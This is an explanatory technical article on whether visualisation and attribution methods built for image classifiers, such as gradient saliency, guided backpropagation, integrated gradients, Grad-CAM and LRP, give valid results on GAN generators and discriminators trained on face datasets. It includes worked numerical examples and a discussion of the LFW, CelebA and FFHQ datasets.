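# Do visualisation methods built for image classifiers work on generative models of faces?

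## Classifiers, adversarial networks and face datasets

Visualisation methods for neural networks turn the numbers inside a trained network into pictures. Researchers built most of them for image classifiers, which take in a photograph and return a label such as "labrador retriever". A generative adversarial network, or GAN, produces images. Its generator turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into an image, and its discriminator scores an image as real or generated. GANs became widely known for photorealistic portraits of people who do not exist, and researchers studying how GANs work often borrowed the tools they already had for classifiers.

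Whether a visualisation method built for classifiers is valid for a generative adversarial network depends on what the method assumes about the network and the images. The discriminator is a classifier with two classes, real and generated, while the generator produces an image from a latent code.

### Inside a convolutional classifier

A convolutional classifier processes an image in layers. The input is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Each unit of the first layer has a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3 for each colour, and the network slides this grid across the image. At every position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them, adds up the products and a constant, and (in most designs) replaces a negative total with zero. If $x_c(u,v)$ is the value of input channel $c$ at position $(u,v)$, unit $k$ gives

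$$h_k(u,v) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{c,i,j} w_{k,c,i,j}\, x_c(u+i,\,v+j)\Big)$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $b_k$ for the constant, and $i$ and $j$ run over the small grid. The full grid of values $h_k$ is the unit's feature map. Because the weights stay the same at every position, a unit that responds to a vertical edge in one corner of the picture responds to the same edge anywhere else.

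The next layer takes these feature maps as input instead of the colours. Between layers the network usually shrinks the maps, by skipping positions or by keeping only the largest value in each small window (max pooling), so later units draw on a wider area of the original image. The last layers combine the maps into one score per label. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an interactive article on combining visualisation methods, describes a layer as a cube with two axes for position and a third for the unit. A unit, also called a channel, is one whole slice of that cube, while "neuron" often means a single cell.

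Feature maps can hold more spatial information than the training labels supplied. In *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) trained a network called LNet first on a thousand object categories and then on tags for facial attributes such as "smiling". None of the tags gave the position of the face, but the averaged feature maps of the fifth convolutional layer were bright over faces and dark elsewhere. By drawing boxes around the bright regions, the team found 93% of the faces at one false alarm per hundred images, compared with 85% for Face++, a commercial detector. A network trained without the object categories produced maps that separated faces poorly from the background.

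Most of the methods in this field also need a gradient. For a score $s$ that depends on input values $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the gradient is the list of partial derivatives $\partial s/\partial x_i$. Each one is the rate at which the score changes as that input changes and the others stay fixed. If the derivative for a pixel is 0.5, raising the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. The backpropagation algorithm computes the whole list in one backward pass through the layers. Training uses derivatives with respect to the weights to adjust them, whereas visualisation keeps the weights fixed and takes derivatives with respect to the pixels or the values inside a hidden layer.

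*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses a simple attribution rule that multiplies a cell's value by the derivative of the score with respect to that value. A cell with value 3 and derivative 0.2 gets a credit of 0.6 towards the score. The rule treats the score as a linear function of the cell's value between 0 and 3, which it generally isn't.

### How a GAN trains

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up the training as a game between two networks over one quantity:

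$$V=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is an image from the training set, and $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of such images. The latent code $z$ is drawn from a fixed distribution $p_z$, and $G(z)$ is the image the generator makes from it. $D(x)$, a number between 0 and 1, is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image came from the training set. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many draws of the variable in its subscript. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to make $V$ large, which requires scores near 1 for photographs and near 0 for generated images, and adjusts the generator's weights to make $V$ small.

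The two updates alternate. The first draws a batch of codes and a batch of photographs and moves the discriminator's weights up the gradient of $V$. The second draws new codes and moves the generator's weights down the gradient of $V$. Goodfellow and colleagues used one discriminator step for each generator step because that took the least computation. If the generator is trained for too long without updating the discriminator, it may map many different codes to the same image.

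They also changed the generator's part of the objective in practice. Early in training the generated images are poor and $D(G(z))$ is close to zero, where the original objective, $\log(1-D(G(z)))$, gives the generator little gradient. If the discriminator ends in the usual S-shaped function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, then at $D(G(z)) = 0.01$ the slope of this objective with respect to that function's input is only 0.01 in size. If the generator instead maximises $\log D(G(z))$, the slope is 0.99, which gives it a usable gradient early in training.

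What does the discriminator's score mean, then? For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

where $p_g$ is the distribution of generated images. An image three times as likely under the training distribution as under the generator's should score 0.75. The score is therefore a comparison with one particular generator at one moment of training, and it would be a mistake to read it as a measure of how much a picture looks like a face. If the generator matched the data perfectly, the best discriminator would output ½ for every image and $V$ would equal $-\log 4$. A constant output also has a gradient of zero everywhere, which would leave a gradient-based heatmap with nothing to show.

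Real training is not guaranteed to reach that point. The proof of convergence assumes that each step can change the distributions directly, but in practice each step changes network weights. Goodfellow's later *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) states that the results depend on convexity and do not apply to deep networks.

When the data are simple enough, you can watch a GAN's generator and discriminator train against each other in full. *GAN Lab* (Kahng, Thorat and colleagues, 2018) presents a browser tool that trains a GAN on points in a plane and draws the discriminator's score as a coloured background behind the real and generated points. The tool uses only two dimensions because projecting high-dimensional data onto a plot would give learners one more thing to interpret. A 250-by-250 colour photograph is a point in 187,500 dimensions, so nobody can draw that background for faces, and visualisation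 has to examine parts of the network instead.

Radford, Metz and Chintala's DCGAN (2015) built its generator and discriminator from convolutional layers and produced faces of 64 by 64 pixels. Progressive GAN (2017), by Karras and colleagues at Nvidia, began training at 4 by 4 pixels and added layers to both networks until the output reached 1024 by 1024. Nvidia's StyleGAN (2018) passes the latent code through a separate eight-layer network and feeds the result into the generator at every resolution, where it rescales the feature maps. Diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it over many steps, have since replaced GANs as the usual choice for general image generation. GANs make an image in a single pass and remain competitive on narrow collections such as faces. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Yiwen Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported that a simplified modern GAN beat StyleGAN2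 on face photographs and compared favourably with diffusion models.

### The training images

Four datasets appear often in this literature. The LFW figures in the table come from *Labeled Faces in the Wild* by Huang, Ramesh and colleagues. The CelebA counts come from MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset* page, and the resolution comes from UCF's *CelebA* page.

| Dataset | Images | Pixels | Labels | Alignment |
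|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 70,000 | 28 × 28, greyscale | digit, 0 to 9 | scaled to one size and centred |
| Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) | 13,233 | 250 × 250, mostly colour | name of the person | none in the original release |
| CelebA | 202,599 | 178 × 218, colour | 40 yes/no attributes, 5 landmarks, identity | aligned version available |
| FFHQ | 70,000 | 1024 × 1024, colour | none | automatic, from detected landmarks |

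MNIST contains 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. Each digit is on a blank background, so almost every non-zero pixel belongs to the digit itself, whereas face photographs include more than the face.

The pictures in LFW come from *Names and Faces in the News*, for which Berg, Berg and colleagues collected about half a million captioned pictures from Yahoo News over roughly two years. Huang and colleagues ran a standard face detector, Viola-Jones, over the raw images, then discarded false detections by hand, along with duplicates and anyone they could not name from the caption or from general knowledge. For each remaining face, they enlarged the detector's box by a factor of 2.2 in each direction, filled any part that fell outside the photograph with black, and resized the result. The original box therefore covers about a fifth of the final picture (1/2.2² ≈ 0.21).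 The rest is hair, shoulders, other people and background, and a GAN trained on the uncropped images has to reproduce all of it, possibly including the black borders.

The names are of limited use for studying a generator because 4,069 of the 5,749 people in LFW appear in only one image, and the average is 2.3 images each. That suits the dataset's original purpose, which was to test whether a program can tell if two photographs show the same person. The detector missed most side views, and according to the dataset's web page, *Labeled Faces in the Wild Home*, there are very few children, no babies, few people over 80 and relatively few women. At 13,233 images, LFW is also small for training a GAN. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a discriminator optimised to completion on a finite dataset would overfit, and the risk is greater with a smaller dataset. A heatmap from an overfitted discriminator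 may reflect quirks of particular training photographs.

Alignment affects almost every picture that a visualisation method produces. For their own experiments, Berg and colleagues trained five detectors for the corners of the eyes and mouth and the tip of the nose, then stretched, rotated and shifted each face so that these points landed in standard places. The original LFW images were not aligned this way, though their faces are usually centred and of similar size. Three aligned versions came later, made with a method called funneling, a neural version of it, and commercial software. Which version a study used matters because, in an aligned set, pixel position alone predicts the facial part quite well. A heatmap that is bright at eye height may therefore look like evidence about eyes when it only reflects a tendency to weight that area of the frame.

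CelebA has the richest labels of the four. A professional labelling company marked forty attributes and five landmark points on every image, and *Facial Attributes* (2018) notes that the cropped version used those hand-marked landmarks for alignment. Liu and colleagues also had LFW labelled with the same forty attributes, calling the result LFWA. The attributes apply to a whole image, so a tag records that a person wears eyeglasses but does not outline them.

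Some tags are also much more reliable than others. The best system in that paper reached 99% accuracy on CelebA for eyeglasses and for hats, but 68% for "big lips" and 66% for "oval face". Part of that gap probably comes from labellers who disagreed about what counts as an oval face. Attributes also tend to occur together. When the team grouped attributes by the weights their classifier gave them, "attractive" and "heavy makeup" fell into the same cluster. Both problems affect anyone who uses CelebA tags to name what a unit or a direction in latent space represents.

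Karras and colleagues released FFHQ (Flickr-Faces-HQ) with StyleGAN. They took the photographs from Flickr, then aligned and cropped them automatically. The dataset covers a wider range of ages, backgrounds and accessories than the high-resolution version of CelebA. It has no attribute or identity labels, so researchers who need them usually label the images with a classifier trained on CelebA, and any errors the classifier makes carry over into their results.

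### Runs, readable, faithful

A claim that a method "works" on a GAN can mean several things. The method *runs* if it returns a result. This is easy to achieve, since backpropagation gives a gradient for nearly any network in a GAN. The result is *readable* if people can say what it depicts. It is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the network does, which is testable. For example, if a heatmap marks the mouth as the reason for a high score, covering the mouth should lower the score more than covering a patch that is dark in the heatmap.

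A footnote in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives a clear example of a result that is readable but not strictly faithful. The network is GoogLeNet, a classifier whose max pooling fills its gradients with noise and checkerboard patterns. To get cleaner pictures, the paper replaces the true gradient of the pooling step with one that spreads credit over the whole window in proportion to each value.

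If a window holds the values 5, 4, 3 and 0 and a gradient of 1.2 arrives from above, the true gradient assigns all 1.2 to the first position, because only the largest value passes through. The altered rule assigns 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0, even though raising the second value from 4 to 4.1 has no effect on the network's output. The resulting heatmap is smoother and easier to read, but it misrepresents how the network responds to small changes. It might still be a rough guide to larger changes, since the second value would pass through if the first fell below 4, but the team did not test this. They used the trick to demonstrate an interface, and they wrote in the same passage that existing attribution methods probably "aren't quite right".

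It is often harder to tell whether a readable result is faithful when the images are faces. Liu and colleagues examined single neurons in a second network, ANet, which they had trained to tell thousands of people apart. For each neuron, they sorted face images by how strongly it responded, then averaged the images with high, medium and low responses. The averages changed smoothly between groups, and they readily gave the neurons names such as "gender" and "race".

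But an average face shows everything that tends to occur with a strong response. A neuron driven by lipstick or long hair would produce much the same series as one driven by the shape of the jaw, and all of them would look like "gender". The paper does give some numerical evidence that individual neurons matter. After further training on attribute tags, the best tenth of the neurons for a given attribute was enough to reach 90% of the full accuracy. This shows that a few neurons carry the information a classifier needs to predict the attribute, but not which visible feature each one responds to. Finding that out would require changing the lipstick, the hair or the jaw in an image while leaving the other two as they were.

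## Why the generator and the discriminator are different cases

The argument for using classifier methods on GANs is short:

1. Both networks in a GAN consist of the same kind of convolutional layers as an image classifier.
2. Visualisation methods for classifiers need only those layers.
3. So the methods apply to both networks in a GAN.

Generators and discriminators have nearly the same layers as image classifiers, but some methods, especially attribution heatmaps, also need an input laid out like an image and an output number with a fixed meaning. A generator doesn't take an image as input, and although a discriminator does, the meaning of its score changes as the generator trains.

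### Shared layers, different ends

*Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?* (Mao, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives the layer sizes of a small GAN for MNIST digits. The GAN's discriminator takes a 32-by-32 image and shrinks it to 16 by 16 positions with 128 units, then 8 by 8 with 256 units, then 4 by 4 with 512, and finally to a list of 128 numbers. A last matrix turns the list into one number, which the S-shaped function turns into the score. The same experiment includes a classifier with the same layers, except that its last matrix produces ten numbers, which softmax turns into ten probabilities. Backpropagation works the same way through either ending, so every gradient method that runs on the classifier also runs on the discriminator.

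The generator goes through the sizes in reverse order. It starts from a latent code of 128 numbers and expands it to 4 by 4, 8 by 8, 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 positions. Each step uses a transposed convolution, which multiplies every input value by a small grid of weights and adds the resulting patches where they overlap. The generator still multiplies and adds with shared weights, and every hidden layer still has feature maps.

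The generator's input code has no spatial positions. The first layer connects each of the code's 128 numbers to all sixteen cells of the 4-by-4 grid, so every unit in the generator depends on the whole code. An early unit in a classifier depends on a small patch of the input picture. For a generator, you can ask which patch of the output a cell affects, but not which patch of the input excites it.

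Methods that compare a feature map with an image transfer fairly directly. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) used this approach to match generator units to objects in the generated scenes. Heatmaps are harder to transfer. Bau and colleagues describe them as highlighting the regions that contribute most to a classifier's prediction, which requires a model that takes an image as input and outputs a prediction.

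| | Classifier | Discriminator | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | image | image | latent code |
| Output | one score per label | one score | image |
| Meaning of one output number | evidence for a label | real or generated, relative to the current generator | brightness of one colour at one pixel |
| Shape of that number's gradient | image | image | latent code |

### The generator's Jacobian

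A network with many outputs has a gradient for each of them. Stacked as the rows of a table, these gradients form the Jacobian. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Region-Based Semantic Factorization in GANs*, write the generator's Jacobian entry by entry as

$$J_{j,k} = \frac{\partial G(z)_j}{\partial z_k}$$

where $j$ is a pixel and $k$ is a position in the latent code. The entry is the rate at which pixel $j$ changes as code number $k$ changes.

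Take a made-up generator with two latent numbers and an image of four grey pixels:

$$G(z_1,z_2)=\begin{pmatrix} z_1 & z_1+z_2 \\ 2z_2 & z_1z_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

At the code $(0.5,\,0.2)$ the top pixels are 0.5 and 0.7 and the bottom pixels are 0.4 and 0.1. With the pixels in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right, the Jacobian at this code is

$$J=\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 1 & 1\\ 0 & 2\\ 0.2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

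Each column is a map of what one latent number changes. The left column, $(1, 1, 0, 0.2)$, has one entry per pixel, so you can fold it back into a 2-by-2 picture that is bright along the top, black at bottom left and dim at bottom right. Raising $z_1$ by 0.1 raises the top pixels by 0.1 each and the bottom right pixel by 0.02, and leaves the bottom left pixel unchanged.

Each row shows how one pixel depends on the latent code. The bottom row, $(0.2, 0.5)$, is for the bottom right pixel. Its entries correspond to the two latent numbers, which have no spatial layout, so they don't form a picture. A classifier's gradient is also a single row of a Jacobian, but its entries correspond to pixels. Applying the classifier method to a generator (choosing an output and differentiating it with respect to the input) therefore gives a list of numbers instead of the heatmap the user expected.

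The columns and rows both describe only one image. At the code $(0.5,\,0.8)$ the left column becomes $(1, 1, 0, 0.8)$, because the effect of $z_1$ on the bottom right pixel depends on $z_2$. In a face generator, a latent number could therefore change much more of the mouth in one portrait than in another.

A row also doesn't show how to change its pixel alone. The top right pixel has the row $(1, 1)$, so the fastest way to brighten it is to raise both latent numbers equally. Raising each by 0.01 brightens it by 0.02, but brightens the bottom left pixel by the same amount. *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis* (2024) reports the same effect in diffusion models. Directions taken from the rows for one region changed the whole image, and in one face they altered both the eyes and the mouth. Zhu and colleagues deal with this in GANs by using all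 the rows at once to look for the change to the code that most alters the pixels inside a chosen box relative to those outside it.

Any score computed on the finished image gives the generator a single output number, like a classifier's. In the small example, the score could be the average of the two bottom pixels. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the code is half the sum of the two bottom rows, $(0.1, 1.25)$, so the score depends mostly on $z_2$. This attribution is correct, but it is still a list of latent numbers. Differentiating the score with respect to the pixels instead gives a proper heatmap, but that calculation doesn't involve the generator, because an average of two pixels has the same gradient whatever network made the image.

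Another option is to train an encoder, a network that maps an image back to its code. Bau and colleagues decided against this because an encoder adds complexity and its own errors, and a heatmap computed through one would reflect the encoder as well as the generator.

The generator's Jacobian is far larger than a classifier's gradient. For a 1024-by-1024 colour image, the gradient has 1024 × 1024 × 3 = 3,145,728 values, one for each value in the image. A generator that produces an image of that size from a 512-number code has a Jacobian with 3,145,728 rows and 512 columns, or about 1.6 billion entries for a single face. Storing them at four bytes each takes 6.4 gigabytes. Some StyleGAN methods use an extended code with a separate set of 512 numbers for each of 18 layers, or 9,216 in all, which brings the total to about 29 billion entries.

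The amount of computation also depends on which part of the table you need. One backward pass gives one row, so backpropagation would need over three million passes for the full table. Changing each latent number slightly in turn and regenerating the image gives approximate columns after only 512 extra images. The columns are also the part that people can look at, and they are the closest thing a generator has to a classifier's heatmap. But GAN training doesn't guarantee that a single latent number controls a single visible property, so a column may be bright over the mouth, the hair and the background at once.

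### The best possible discriminator

The discriminator has the right shapes for a heatmap, but its score is only a comparison with the current generator. The formula for the best possible score, $D^*(x)$, has a short proof by Goodfellow and colleagues. The quantity that the discriminator maximises is a sum over images, and each image contributes

$$p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))$$

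If the discriminator can give every image any score, independently of the others, each term can be maximised separately. Suppose an image has density 0.6 under the training distribution and 0.2 under the generator's. Its term is $0.6\log D + 0.2\log(1-D)$, which equals −0.555 at $D=0.5$, −0.450 at $D=0.75$ and −0.524 at $D=0.9$. The derivative is zero where

$$\frac{0.6}{D}=\frac{0.2}{1-D}$$

and solving this gives $D = 0.6/(0.6+0.2) = 0.75$. With $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ and $p_g(x)$ in place of the two numbers, the same step gives the general formula.

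If the generator improves until its density at this image is also 0.6, the best score falls from 0.75 to 0.5, even though the photograph is unchanged. A classifier's target for "labrador retriever" doesn't shift in this way, because the labels stay fixed during training.

The formula also shows what a gradient heatmap of an ideal discriminator would contain. Before the final S-shaped function, the ideal network's output is

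$$\log\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)}=\log p_{\text{data}}(x)-\log p_g(x)$$

The discriminator's gradient is the difference between two gradients, one for the distribution of real images and one for the distribution of generated images. A pixel is bright in the heatmap if a small change to it alters the size of one density relative to the other.

A generator might draw eyes perfectly and hair badly. If we assume for simplicity that eyes and hair vary independently, the density of each image is the product of an eye factor and a hair factor. The eye factor is the same for real and generated images, so it cancels when one log density is subtracted from the other. The gradient is therefore zero at every pixel around the eyes, and the map highlights only the hair. Someone who read it as a classifier heatmap might conclude that the discriminator had learned nothing about eyes, but the gradient is zero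 there because the generator's eyes have no faults to detect. If later training fixes the hair but spoils the teeth, the highlighted region moves to the mouth.

*Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) adds that a discriminator usually receives images only from the current generator, so it learns the latest distribution and disregards earlier ones. Two copies of one discriminator saved thousands of training steps apart could therefore give different heatmaps for the same photograph without either being wrong.

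The proof also doesn't cover the score for images that neither distribution can produce. Covering the mouth with a grey square, a common way to check a heatmap, creates such an image if neither the photographs nor the generator's faces ever contain grey squares. The score will change, but the theory gives no reason to expect the change to measure the mouth's importance.

### When the score goes flat

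When a generator matches the data, the ideal discriminator gives a score of one half to every image that the two distributions produce. The formula does not fix the score on other images, and photographs of faces probably fill a very small part of the space of all pixel grids. The score must then be flat for changes that turn one plausible face into another. It could still slope for changes that produce an image outside the set of face photographs, such as adding static to the cheeks, so the heatmap may not be blank.

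Modern training methods discourage this remaining slope too. *Image Generation Models* (2026) explains that the generator's updates pass through the discriminator's gradient, so a generator that has matched the data stops changing most easily if that gradient is zero on real images. The R1 penalty pushes training towards this by adding

$$R_1(D)=\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\lVert\nabla_x D(x)\rVert^2\big]$$

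to the discriminator's loss, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\lVert\nabla_x D(x)\rVert$ is the length of the gradient with respect to the pixels. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) uses R1 together with R2, the same penalty on generated images. These penalties shrink exactly what a gradient heatmap displays. An older method, WGAN-GP, has a different penalty that encourages a non-zero slope even when the generator is perfect. A heatmap from such a discriminator would still show a pattern at that point, but the pattern would come from the penalty, since the generated faces would have no faults.

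The score also flattens when the discriminator separates real from generated images perfectly. According to *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), if the sets of real and generated images don't overlap, some discriminator outputs exactly 1 on every real image and 0 on every generated one. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) states that, as a result, such a discriminator has a gradient of zero everywhere.

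A near-perfect discriminator is easy to produce in practice. The 2017 paper reports training a new discriminator from scratch against a frozen DCGAN generator. The discriminator's error quickly fell towards zero, even when the generator had trained for 25 epochs and its samples were remarkably good. Its accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 steps.

A gradient heatmap of the discriminator's score $D$ can look just as vivid when the score is nearly flat as when it is steep. The gradient of $D$ equals $D(1-D)$ times the gradient of the logit, the number passed to the sigmoid. At $D=0.999$ that factor is about 0.001, so the heatmap for $D$ is about a thousand times fainter than the one for the logit. But plotting tools commonly rescale a heatmap until its brightest pixel is white, which cancels the factor. Only the size of the gradient before rescaling would then reveal that the score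 is nearly flat.

Real discriminators also train on finite sets of images. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) shows that a training set and a batch of generated images share no images, with probability 1, even if the two distributions are identical. Training therefore pushes the discriminator to separate these particular images instead of outputting one half for all of them, whatever the size of the dataset. So even with a perfect face generator, the discriminator's heatmap would probably show a pattern caused by overfitting.

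A completely blank heatmap is a limiting case, and Chen, Zhai and Houlsby (2018), in *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting*, considered the GANs of the time far from the optimal solution. The heatmap depends on the generator's current faults throughout training.

### Does the discriminator know less about faces?

Bau and colleagues chose to study the generator because, they argued, it must represent all the information needed to approximate the training distribution, while the discriminator learns only to tell real images from generated ones.

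For the generator, this holds only for what it succeeds in drawing. A generator that never draws hats need not hold any information about them. As the same paper points out, the values in any hidden layer determine the finished image, so they certainly contain the information about whatever it shows. The question to investigate is whether people can find that information in individual units.

The claim about the discriminator is accurate for the ideal score, as the eyes and hair example shows. A constant score would need no features. But trained discriminators do hold reusable features, as Radford, Metz and Chintala found when they used features from DCGAN's discriminator to classify other images. Chen, Lucic and colleagues (2018) measured this in *Self-Supervised GANs via Auxiliary Rotation Loss* by fitting a simple linear classifier to a discriminator's feature maps. On CIFAR-10, a set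 of small photographs in ten categories, features from an ordinary GAN's discriminator gave 77.8% accuracy, and those from a GAN given the category labels gave 78.0%.

On ImageNet, the ordinary discriminator's features reached only 8.3% accuracy, compared with 33.7% for the version with labels. Guessing among the thousand categories would score 0.1%, so the features contained some information about category, but not much. Their accuracy rose early in training and fell after 500,000 steps, which Chen and colleagues interpret as forgetting. However, the GAN was also becoming unstable at about that point and some runs collapsed, so the fall does not clearly show that a discriminator discards features as its generator improves. They also trained on the high-resolution version of CelebA but did not test the features there because it has no category labels, so it is unclear how far these results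 extend to faces.

Mao and colleagues offer an explanation from linear algebra for why a discriminator would keep features that its score doesn't need. The last matrix multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so many different sets of features can give the same total. With two features and weights 1 and −1, an image with features (3, 1) and one with features (7, 5) both get 2. With 128 features and one output, there are 127 independent ways to change the features without changing the score, so the real-or-fake task permits this variety, though it doesn't require it.

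The paper tested how much the task contributes by training a discriminator alongside a classifier that had to tell which of several generators had made an image. When the two networks shared all their feature layers, their features gave 95.9% accuracy at recognising MNIST digits. When they shared none, the discriminator's features gave 93.1% and the classifier's 95.8%. On CIFAR-10, the gap reached 6.6 percentage points with only two layers separated. So a real-or-fake task produces useful features, but weaker ones than a task with several categories. The team did not include an untrained network for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 93.1% came from adversarial training.

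*Structural Adversarial Objectives for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) similarly conjectures that a standard discriminator learns some aspects of the meaning of images, but perhaps not all. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) identifies stable end points of training at which the discriminator has learned a representation of the data, though these usually require extra assumptions about the kind of discriminator. The reason Bau and colleagues gave is therefore correct about what GAN training guarantees, but it understates what discriminators learn.

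Visualising a discriminator's features can give a different picture from visualising its score. A unit may respond to eyes across thousands of photographs even though eyes contribute nothing to the score. The label "eyes" for that unit and a heatmap of the score that is dark over the eyes would then both be correct.

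## Attribution heatmaps on real-or-fake scores and generated images

An attribution heatmap divides the credit for one output number among the pixels of an image. The number is usually a label's logit (its value before softmax) for a classifier, and the logit of the real-or-fake score for a discriminator. The common methods divide the credit differently, even on a network small enough to work through by hand.

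### The formulas on a two-pixel network

Take an image with two pixels, $x_1=3$ and $x_2=1$, and a network with two hidden units and one score:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\qquad S=2h_1-h_2$$

The hidden units have the values 4 and 2, so the score is 6.

**Gradient saliency** is the plain gradient, $\partial S/\partial x_i$. Both hidden units are active, so the derivative is $2\cdot1-1\cdot1=1$ for the first pixel and $2\cdot1-1\cdot(-1)=3$ for the second. A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, giving (3, 3), which adds up to the score.

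**Guided backpropagation** changes the backward pass. In the notation of Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, lightly simplified, a unit with value $f$ that receives the gradient $R$ from above passes on

$$R' = \mathbf{1}[R>0]\;\mathbf{1}[f>0]\;R$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Ordinary backpropagation already includes the condition on $f$. The extra condition on $R$ discards negative gradients. In the example, −1 arrives at $h_2$ and becomes 0, so all the credit goes through $h_1$ and the map is (2, 2). The pixels now look equally important, although the score is three times as sensitive to the second one.

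**Integrated gradients** averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image $\bar x$ to the real image:

$$E_i(x)=(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S\big(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The credits add up to $S(x)-S(\bar x)$. The averaging helps when a score has flattened out. Suppose a score equals one pixel's brightness up to 1 and then stays at 1. At brightness 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient saliency shows nothing. Along the path from 0 to 2 the gradient is 1 for half the way and 0 for the rest, so integrated gradients gives the pixel $2\times0.5=1$, the whole score.

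*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, lists the baseline among the hidden choices that can change a result. This choice is awkward for GANs. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) scaled their training images to between −1 and 1, so the usual all-zero baseline is a mid-grey picture for their discriminator. With that baseline, black pixels can receive credit but mid-grey ones can't. The path from the baseline to a face also passes through partly greyed-out versions of the face, and training constrains their scores as little as it does the score of a face with a grey square over the mouth.

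**Grad-CAM** works on the last convolutional layer. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of unit $k$ at position $(i,j)$ and $Z$ is the number of positions, then

$$\alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\sum_k\alpha_kA^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Grad-CAM gives each unit one weight, the score's derivative averaged over all positions, and then adds up the weighted feature maps. In a classifier whose last step averages each feature map, this averaging loses nothing because the derivative is the same at every position. DCGAN's discriminator instead flattens its last feature maps, which gives every position its own weight. Suppose a unit responds to hair, with a weight of +0.5 in the top half of the picture and −0.5 in the bottom half. The average is zero, so Grad-CAM leaves the unit out of the heatmap, even though hair at the top raises the score and hair at the bottom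 lowers it. A discriminator trained on aligned faces could easily learn weights like these.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) starts with the score itself and hands it down layer by layer. Each unit $j$ splits its relevance $R_j$ among the inputs $i$ beneath it in proportion to what each one contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{w_{ji}h_i}{\sum_k w_{jk}h_k}\,R_j$$

The two hidden units have relevances of 8 and −2, their contributions to the score of 6. Unit $h_1$ received 3 from the first pixel and 1 from the second, so its relevance of 8 is split into 6 and 2. Unit $h_2$ received 3 and −1, so its relevance of −2 is split into −3 and 1. Adding these amounts for each pixel gives (3, 3), the same as gradient × input. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, note that the two methods give the same result in general for networks made of linear layers, max pooling and units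 that replace negative totals with zero.

That equality can fail when units have biases, which are constants added to their totals. If $h_1$ has a bias of 4, it equals 8 and the score becomes 14. The gradient doesn't change, so gradient × input still gives (3, 3), which adds up to 8 less than the score. If the LRP denominators count only the pixels' contributions, LRP splits $h_1$'s relevance of 16 into 12 and 4. The map becomes (9, 5), which adds up to 14 because LRP has assigned the bias's share to the pixels.

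| Method | No bias, score 6 | Bias of 4 on $h_1$, score 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Guided backpropagation | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Gradient × input | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| LRP, bias shared among the pixels | (3, 3) | (9, 5) |

LRP and gradient × input differ here only in how they treat biases. If LRP treats the bias as a third input with the constant value 1, it also gives (3, 3) and assigns the remaining 8 to the bias. Sharing the bias among the pixels can be badly misleading when they contribute little. With contributions of 0.03 and 0.01 and the same bias, $h_1$ would still pass down about 8 points, all of them to two nearly black pixels. LRP implementations often add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by nearly zero, but that doesn't help here. Batch normalisation, which DCGAN uses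 in most layers of both networks, shifts each unit's values by a constant, which adds such biases throughout a discriminator.

### The bedroom discriminator

In an early use of a classifier heatmap on a GAN, Radford and colleagues trained a DCGAN on a little over three million bedroom photographs and applied guided backpropagation to its discriminator. They visualised the responses of single units in the last convolutional layer rather than the real-or-fake score. They displayed the strongest responses of the first six units, and the highlighted patches included beds and windows. A significant minority of the units responded to beds. With random filters instead of trained ones, the same display showed little that a person could name.

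The random filters are a sensible control, but they don't test the heatmap method alone, because a display of a unit's strongest responses depends on which images excite the unit as well as on the map drawn over them. A random unit probably responds most to a haphazard mixture of images, so its display would look less meaningful even if the heatmap method drew the same edges on every picture. The comparison is decent evidence that training changed what the units respond to, but weaker evidence that guided backpropagation correctly marks the pixels responsible for those responses.

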